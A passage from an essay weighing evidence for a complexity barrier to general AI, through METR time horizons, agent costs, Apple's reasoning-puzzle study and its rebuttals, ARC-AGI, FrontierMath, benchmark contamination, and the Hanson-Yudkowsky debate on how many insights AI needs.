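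Human time may be a misleading measure of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so their horizons grew faster than their ability. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises more regularly, so the later growth is harder to dismiss.

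### Does reliability lag behind?

A system that fails half the time is often useless. Ord has proposed a simple model of why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Ord compares this to a half-life. The table applies both this model and METR's curve, with β = 1, to a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

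| Required success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. The 99% figures are extrapolations, and METR has too few runs to check them well.

The gap is large, but in both models the higher-reliability horizons are fixed fractions of h, so they double whenever h does. A barrier to reliability would make the fractions shrink as tasks got longer. METR's 80% horizon shows no clear sign of this. It rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to those four hours in early 2026, about a dozen doublings.

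*Agent economics*, another forum essay, derives something much more like a barrier from the half-life model. If an agent's half-life is one hour, it completes a ten-hour task only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. The cost per success therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's wages grow only in proportion. Cutting the price of each attempt in half would add only about an hour to the tasks worth giving to the agent. (The author later revised the model after a comment from Ord.)

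The argument is sound if nobody can check the work until the end. If someone can check each hour's work and repeat only the hours that failed, the ten-hour task takes about 20 one-hour attempts. According to the essay, the half-life matters most, and extending it requires a breakthrough in how systems keep learning. But the half-life is the same quantity as METR's 50% horizon, which has been doubling for years on METR's tasks.

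### Expensive records and falling prices

Longer horizons may be getting less affordable. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, with OpenAI's o3 the most expensive. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

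An attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task therefore cost $525. Since half of these attempts fail, each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for a person. Ord found that the hourly cost tended to rise with the horizon, and called this moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending. He also listed serious limitations. The chart covered only a few models, METR's estimates of OpenAI's prices may have been several times too high, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date.

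These costs are for models that were new and working at the edge of their ability. Epoch AI tracked how the price of a fixed level of performance changes over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini produced 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that the price generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If this applied to o3's tasks, a success that cost $1,050 would cost between $105 and $210 a year later, close to the human price.

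Epoch warns that the estimate may be too optimistic. Developers often train small, cheap models to imitate larger ones, which do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. There may also be a minimum size for a broadly capable model. Even so, the price of a fixed ability has fallen, while the barrier hypothesis predicts that new methods will not lower it.

The price of each new record can keep rising at the same time. Whether developers will keep paying depends on what the results are worth. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* summarised OpenAI's view: the value of better models is also growing exponentially. If so, investors may fund many more increases, but their spending would be evidence of demand rather than of how hard intelligence is to produce.

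### What does one more point cost?

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the index should rise by about 15 points a year, which is close to the rate Epoch itself has measured. With training computation growing fourfold a year, the increase for each point is

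$$4^{1/15} \approx 1.10$$

So each point takes about 10% more computation than the last. Ten more points take 2.5 times as much, and 100 more take about 10,000 times as much. This looks like the exponential growth in computation that the barrier hypothesis predicts.

Better algorithms also contributed to the 15 points. If they tripled the value of each unit of computation every year, effective computation grew twelvefold, and each point required 12^(1/15), or about 1.18 times as much. Without better algorithms, the same growth in computation would have added only about eight points a year. But the algorithms also cut the computation needed to match any earlier score by two-thirds each year. Our estimate thus combines the steep growth in computation that any one method needs with the savings from a steady stream of new methods. It also leaves out the computation that models use when they answer,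 which has become a large part of the cost.

The scale of the index is a deeper problem. Epoch chose it, and a point has no natural size. By the rule of thumb, a rise of 15 points means that the 80% horizon doubles three times, so tasks become eight times as long. If computation C quadruples while task length T grows eightfold, then

$$C \propto T^{\log 4/\log 8} = T^{2/3}$$

If we measure progress by task length in hours instead of index points, the computation required grows more slowly than task length. Even if we use the twelvefold growth in effective computation, it grows as task length to the power of about 1.2. The same data therefore show exponential growth in computation when progress is measured in index points, but polynomial growth when it is measured in hours. Task length is a natural quantity, unlike index points, but Fithian's results show that it isn't a neutral measure of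 difficulty either. Until someone can justify a scale, the shape of the curve can't establish a barrier or rule one out.

### Benchmarks and real work

The lengths in these calculations come from test tasks, and Naam had already pointed out that AI systems did much worse on OpenAI's internal research tasks. His newer comparison adds Google, where agents handled research tasks of about 9 minutes at an 80% success rate. The figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

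However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on longer tasks rose quickly. Between March and October, it went from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Use also rose. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from heavier use.

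Naam's and OpenAI's numbers suggest that length is not the main difficulty. On METR's curve with β = 1, a system that completes 80% of 16-minute tasks would complete only about 26% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks of about that length, so their success fell more slowly with length than the curve predicts, but they still failed at many short tasks. Their success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. If the number of possibilities grew explosively with task length, we would expect length to matter more than it did.

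Tasks that require judgement may be a better place to look for a barrier. Marcus predicted in 2025 that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. METR's November tests partly support him. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because developers can't check answers quickly and automatically. But these results come from a single round of measurements, so they can't show whether the models are improving slowly at these tasks or hardly at all.

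## Which problems would test for a barrier?

Intelligence has no natural scale, so we can't tell from trends in index points or task lengths whether a barrier exists. Problems whose size can be measured directly, such as a puzzle that grows one piece at a time, avoid this difficulty, but most of them would still be poor tests.

A test for a barrier needs a problem that people can solve with little effort, even as it grows. If a problem is exponentially hard for everyone, a machine's failure at it is not evidence that machines lack something people have. Codebreaking, for example, defeats people as well as machines. A machine's success at such a problem would still be evidence against a barrier.

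Suppose a program simulates a village, writes a diary of who met whom and what they said, and generates a question about who has heard of the stolen bicycle. A reader who takes notes needs roughly twice as long for a diary with twice as many entries. The tester can lengthen the diary and record how much the computing for each correct answer costs. Suppose a system needs $1 of computing to answer reliably about 10 entries. If the cost grows in proportion to length, 20, 40 and 80 entries cost $2, $4 and $8. If every ten extra entries multiply the cost by ten, the same diaries cost $10, $1,000 and $10 million. A system that stops before reaching an answer fails the test, but the tester doesn't learn how much a correct answer would have cost.

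The simulation also supplies the right answer, so nobody has to judge the reply. It can produce a new diary for every test, so the answers can't be in the training data. Before the test, the sceptic should name the system size, budget and range of methods for which they predict failure, and the optimist should say what result would count as failure. Bender and Koller's prediction about "three plus five" was useful because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

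### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known attempt at such a test came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one.
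- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue counters swap places along a line that has one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Versions of the same models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to about zero. The reasoning models also used fewer tokens for reasoning as they approached the sizes at which they failed, though they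 had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The Tower of Hanoi drew the most attention. To move n discs, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and 20 take 1,048,575. At one move a second, without mistakes, that is about 17 minutes for ten discs and 12 days for 20.

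The time needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi grows exponentially with the number of discs for any solver, because the solution is exponentially long. The number of moves is a fairer measure of the puzzle's size. Each move is easy to find, because a player can alternate between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc.

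Even a small, constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop suddenly as discs are added. The table is for a hypothetical system that gets each move right with the same probability.

| Discs | Moves | No mistakes, if 99.9% of moves are right | No mistakes, if 99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
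| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |

The system is no worse at the thousandth move than at the first, but a graph of the last column would look like a collapse between five and ten discs.

Another experiment by Apple's team matters more for the barrier debate. They put a step-by-step algorithm for Hanoi in the prompt, and later did the same for Checker Jumping, but the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a further weakness in following logical steps, and it may be one. But the result counts against the oldest argument for a barrier, the combinatorial explosion. If the models had failed because they had too many possibilities to search, an algorithm that makes the search unnecessary should have helped.

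### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also wrote that models run out of output tokens on the large puzzles.

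Running out of room can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen concedes that the models usually failed before nine discs, and suggests that they cut their answers short deliberately. Some did announce that they would stop to avoid writing too much. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 discs and reported where the first mistakes came. The first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves with eight discs and within about the first 100 with ten, before the models had run out of room.

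But a steady error rate could also produce these early mistakes. If 1% of moves are wrong, the first mistake in a tall tower comes after about 100 moves on average, however many discs there are. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness with which DeepSeek-R1 picks its words. It then failed at eight discs every time, whereas with randomness it had succeeded in 18% of attempts. So the mistakes weren't due only to random word choice, but this doesn't rule out a steady error rate, because a model can calculate a wrong move without any randomness.

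Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be statistically reliable. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that letting a model use tools is like letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is reasonable if the question is how well a language model reasons unaided. But a test for a barrier to machines should allow tools, because a model that writes and runs a program is still a machine, and people may use pencil and paper. The better objection is that the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so neither version of the task tests a model on a new problem.

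The mistake in River Crossing was more serious. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original study counted every failure against the models. Shojaee and colleagues now use only cases with fewer than six pairs, and point out that most models failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. The same models could make 100 correct moves in Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few. If so, the comparison between the puzzles measures familiarity as much as complexity.

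*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The reason is easy to see. A boat for four can take two complete pairs across and bring one back, again and again. No actor ever leaves their own agent, and 100 pairs get across in 197 trips. With three seats the pairs have to split up, and few sequences of moves are safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and someone who predicted failure because 100 pairs can be arranged in so many ways would have been wrong. (This is McCarthy's point about dividing a problem into parts.)

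*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes a version of Hanoi in which Gemini had to produce only a few moves at a time from the current position, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem. It still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four, often moving the same discs back and forth without breaking any rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also uses Hanoi, partly because it has a solution for every number of discs.

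### Did reasoning fail, or did small errors add up?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation without any collapse of reasoning. Language models calculate each new token by giving weights to the earlier ones. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that these weights are always slightly off, that the errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy needs only two numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

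$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. For long tasks, the formula makes accuracy roughly proportional to 1/c², so doubling the length cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The number of attempts needed for one success therefore grows only polynomially with c, although this drop in accuracy also looks like a collapse. With a constant chance of error per token, the number of attempts would grow exponentially with c. In Hanoi, c doubles with every disc, so even under this formula the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of discs.

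Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, arithmetic and Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, and better than a constant chance of error per token. It failed completely on one task until they modified the problem. A good fit also doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, and where accuracy is close to zero the formula is hard to check. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.)

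If small errors are the problem, correcting them early should postpone the failure. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. They asked a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, they sampled answers, discarded any that were too long or in the wrong format, and stopped when one of the rest led every other by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

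The arithmetic shows why voting is so effective. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a million correct moves in a row is about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total computation grows in proportion to s ln s. A task ten times as long therefore takes slightly more than ten times the computation.

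Meyerson and colleagues had to supply the strategy and divide the task into steps, so Lighthill's complaint that the intelligence comes from the programmers applies. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. Some steps were much harder than average for the model, and one took 18 rounds. If each call had to produce m moves, the cost would rise exponentially with m, because whole sequences would rarely match. The experiment is good evidence that carrying out a known procedure doesn't run into a barrier, but it doesn't show how hard it is for a machine to find the procedure.

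Newer models have moved the point of failure. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, most of which had five or six levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro solved logical satisfiability problems up to level six, while most other models failed from level three onward. Only DeepSeek solved the hardest Rubik's Cube, and no model solved the hardest problem about measuring water with jugs.

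An abrupt failure can't distinguish real algorithmic reasoning from pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues reasoned that algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while pattern matching would fail abruptly. But they also note that if a model gets each of L steps right with probability p, it succeeds with a probability of about pᴸ, which can fall very sharply. They define the point of collapse as the place where accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a place. They also didn't raise the token budget as the puzzles grew. Their results show that each of these models had limits under those conditions, but not how much computing it would take to exceed them.

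### ARC-AGI

Textbook puzzles are a poor test of whether a system can deal with something unfamiliar. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test this ability. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no specialist knowledge, and a computer can check the answers.

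For five years language models did badly on the test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 88%, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per task. By early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The cost of a high score had fallen more than 8,000-fold in little over a year, so there was no barrier on this test.

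The foundation released a harder edition in March 2025, whose tasks often combine several rules. At least two people solved each task within two attempts, though the average person scored only about 60%. Leading models at first scored below 10%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People could solve every game, but the best AI score at release was 0.5%. That score reflects efficiency as well as completion, because the scoring rule at launch squared the ratio of a human player's actions to the system's. A system that took twice as many actions as the human to finish a level got 25% for it.

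Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web objected that the higher score came from the harness, not the model. The foundation uses 62.7% when comparing models, and has said it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

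The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival model, because both get the same help. For the claim that no feasible machine can do this, the relevant score is 99.9%, because a model and its harness together are a machine. Engineers may have fitted the harness to these particular games, however. Running the same harness, unchanged, on games its makers have never seen would test this.

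AI systems start again near zero on each new edition of ARC-AGI, while people cope without special training, because the designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. The low opening scores are therefore weaker evidence of a barrier than how quickly AI catches up afterwards, and the gap has closed faster each time. Rising spending may explain part of this. ARC-AGI also has no problem size to increase in steps, only three editions that differ in several ways, so nobody can use it to plot how the required resources grow with problem size.

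### Mathematics that defeats most people

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, doesn't meet the requirement that people can solve the problems with little effort. Mathematicians write new problems for it whose answers a computer can check, and those in Tier 4, the hardest set, can take specialists weeks. AI failure on them would have been weak evidence of a barrier, since nearly everyone fails. The best AI score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, but in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

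Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, though Epoch kept some back. Both facts make the exact scores less reliable, but neither could plausibly account for a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

Unsolved problems are safer tests, because their solutions can't be in anyone's training data. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that the model had found existing papers. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

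To use such a list as a test, the organisers would have to search the literature first, fix the computing budget for each problem, and publish the failures too. Suppose a system solves 10 of 100 problems with a budget of $100 per problem, 20 with $1,000, and 30 with $10,000. Solving ten more problems then takes ten times the budget per problem, which is the pattern a barrier would predict, at least for that system. If the next system solves 30 with $100 per problem, the pattern came from the old system's method. A headline that AI has solved an Erdős problem doesn't give enough information to tell these cases apart.

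### Contamination and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith think benchmark scores are poor evidence for general AI. Much of their case concerns SWE-bench, which gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and checks its fixes with each project's own tests. Top systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this set in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed and finding serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected solutions that worked. The audit also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign of contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data.

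Contamination inflates a model's score, while tests that reject working solutions lower it. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A model stuck near 80% might therefore be close to the limit of the test, not of its own ability. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated ability and mention only in passing that some of its flaws would have understated it.

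Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, is more informative. This test includes unpublished code from private companies. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to contamination. To measure that, a tester would need old and new problems of equal difficulty.

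Contamination is also hard to detect. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which testers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the question before. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable in all circumstances. Selection distorts other scores. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

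Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They say the faults weaken the evidence that machines are becoming generally intelligent, but are not evidence that general machine intelligence doesn't exist.

Landgrebe and Smith want tests whose material is constantly renewed, and they cite Apple's puzzles as early confirmation that machines will fail such tests. The puzzles are a poor choice because Tower of Hanoi is among the most familiar puzzles in computing, and the worst River Crossing results came from cases with no solution. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the test they want because the ARC Prize Foundation scores models on unpublished games. Scores on those games have risen quickly. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the games are still too regular to resemble life, but they would then need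 a way to measure novelty, which their prediction lacks.

### Can any finite set of tasks show generality?

Even a perfect benchmark contains a limited number of tasks. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random and a system succeeds at all of them, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails at fewer than 1% of tasks, by the same arithmetic as with the dark pictures. This bound holds only for the distribution the tasks came from.

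*The Relativity of AGI* defines a system as general only relative to a family of tasks, their probabilities, a scoring method and a resource budget. It argues that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make a system lose its status as an AGI, by making tasks it fails more common. But a tiny change matters only to a system that had barely passed. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability to different tasks changes the average by at most 0.01. A large change, such as a move from exam questions to running a hospital, can matter a great deal.

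The same paper argues that no program can correctly certify every AGI. The reasoning resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose an inspector program could always tell whether another program was an AGI. If we modify an AGI so that it has to finish some calculation before doing anything else, the modified program is an AGI only if the calculation eventually stops. The inspector could therefore decide whether any calculation stops, which is impossible. A time limit weakens this argument, because the inspector can run the calculation until the limit. Few people need a perfect inspector anyway, and pilot licensing, for example, relies on imperfect tests.

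So no finite set of tasks can prove generality, but a test for a barrier doesn't need to prove it. A tester can give a system one unfamiliar kind of task after another, record the resources it needs to master each, and measure how they grow over that limited range. The trend in resources matters more than the total, as with the twentieth city for driverless taxis.

The predictions in the table are for systems in general, not for one method.

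| Problem and its size | Prediction if there is a barrier | Prediction if there is none | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, by number of moves | The cost per correct move keeps rising steeply, even with error correction | The cost per move stays nearly constant | Single models often failed from about eight discs. Meyerson and colleagues completed 20 discs with voting and a supplied strategy |
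| River Crossing in a boat for four, by number of pairs | Systems fail as the number of pairs grows | The work grows in proportion to the number of pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it with 100 pairs, according to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar games, by number of kinds mastered | Each new kind costs at least as much as the last | New kinds get cheaper | The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on the standard harness, but this is not a curve of cost against number of kinds |
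| New mathematics problems, by difficulty for experts | Harder tiers stay out of reach after methods change | Harder tiers fall in turn, and then become cheaper | FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, with corrections to the problems in between |
| Repairs to unpublished software, by length of the repair | Costs grow explosively with length, whatever the method | Costs grow moderately, and new methods reduce them | Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, which gives a single point and no curve |
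| Simulated village diaries, by number of entries | Costs multiply with each fixed addition to the diary | Costs grow roughly in proportion to length, as they do for a reader with notes | None, since the test is hypothetical |

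## Would one breakthrough settle the question?

People often announce a breakthrough when test scores rise steeply, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. They may mean that one new idea is enough to build general AI, or that one success has refuted the claim of a complexity barrier. Evidence for one claim is not always evidence for the other. If general AI needs fifty more ideas and researchers find one a year, it is fifty years away, but there is no barrier. A barrier would exist only if each idea made the next one much harder to find, without limit.

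### A few deep insights or many small ones?

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog they shared about how many ideas general AI needs. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they met for a live debate in June 2011. Yudkowsky thought an AI could improve itself from modest ability to far beyond human level within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as a chain of inventions, each making the next possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

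In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. If a few powerful insights remain, the first team to find one could build an AI that finds the next one faster than all its rivals put together. If progress takes thousands of small improvements, no team is likely to get that far ahead.

Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from people. Humans dominate their close relatives the chimpanzees, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Both facts suggest that some general feature of a brain's design matters a great deal. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, which brings few benefits until there is enough of it. He said the link between mental abilities could come from something as simple as brain chemistry.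 He added that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that AI successes usually came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

Hanson had made a neater argument ten years earlier, in a message that Yudkowsky quotes in *Re: Singularity* (1998). He argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky replied by citing new research on evolution, which found that the sizes of helpful mutations followed an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, the largest tenth of the mutations account for about a third of the total progress. If ideas in AI were like that, a few would matter far more than the rest, but they wouldn't be enough without the small ones.

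*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. It credits him with expecting that more computing power would make old methods work. But Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people write down millions of facts in a formal language, and today's language models were developed without anything from Cyc. They contain a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they learned it from text.

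Readers of the review disagreed about who had been right about insights. One pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had credited GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many small changes. Another thought that the main difference was more computing power, and that the transformer, the design both models shared, rests on a very simple idea. A third thought that researchers in 2008 would have found today's papers more useful than today's chips. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued, because such simple designs had generalized.

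One small case supports Hanson. Volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible had cut the training time 15-fold by early 2025, through 21 changes. On average, each change made training only about 14% faster (1.14²¹ ≈ 15). But all of them were improvements to a transformer, so the case is better evidence of what follows a big idea than of how often big ideas are needed.

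Neither man thought general AI was infeasible. They disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive and who would control it. Even if Hanson were completely right, building it would require no more than working through a long list of tasks.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge of a subject into AI programs. This helped at first, but in the long run general methods that could use more computing power did much better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He singled out search and learning because both keep improving as computers get faster. The lesson was bitter because researchers had hoped their own understanding would matter more.

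If Sutton is right, designers don't have to discover the contents of a mind piece by piece, because a good learning method can find them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that people still design the learning systems, including the bias that makes convolutional networks well suited to photographs. He also noted that the networks need huge numbers of examples, while a child needs few.

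Sutton's lesson that researchers should prefer methods that can use more computing is a generalization from past cases. It can't guarantee that a suitable method exists for every ability, or that the computing each method needs will be affordable.

### Can a short program learn everything?

How simple a general learner can be is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a program reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) suggests calling such a predictor universal if it eventually converges to correct predictions on every pattern a computer could produce. Ray Solomonoff described an elegant universal predictor in the 1960s, but no computer can run it exactly.

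In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a real program could come close. He gave the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it.

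The proof has three steps:

1. Take any predictor p and write a program that runs p, sees what it will guess next, and outputs the opposite digit.
2. The resulting sequence defeats p every time. Its program consists of p and a short piece of extra code of some fixed length c, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p.
3. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p itself has a complexity of more than n − c.

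For example, suppose p guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The first digit is the opposite of its guess, 1. p then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. p gets every digit wrong, even though a child could learn the pattern.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence up to complexity n, so his limit is nearly exact. He concluded that elegant and highly general theories of prediction don't exist for real computers. This seems to support Hanson, or even the existence of a barrier, because a more general learner must be a longer program.

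But the length grows only in proportion to n, and a billion bits fit on a phone. The theorem also requires success on every sequence, including one built to defeat the predictor. Legg gave examples of how much a short program can learn when the data have a helpful structure. For example, a block of a million random digits that repeats forever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a program of a few lines can learn it by looking for the shortest repeating block that fits everything so far. The program doesn't have to contain the million bits because it gets them from the data.

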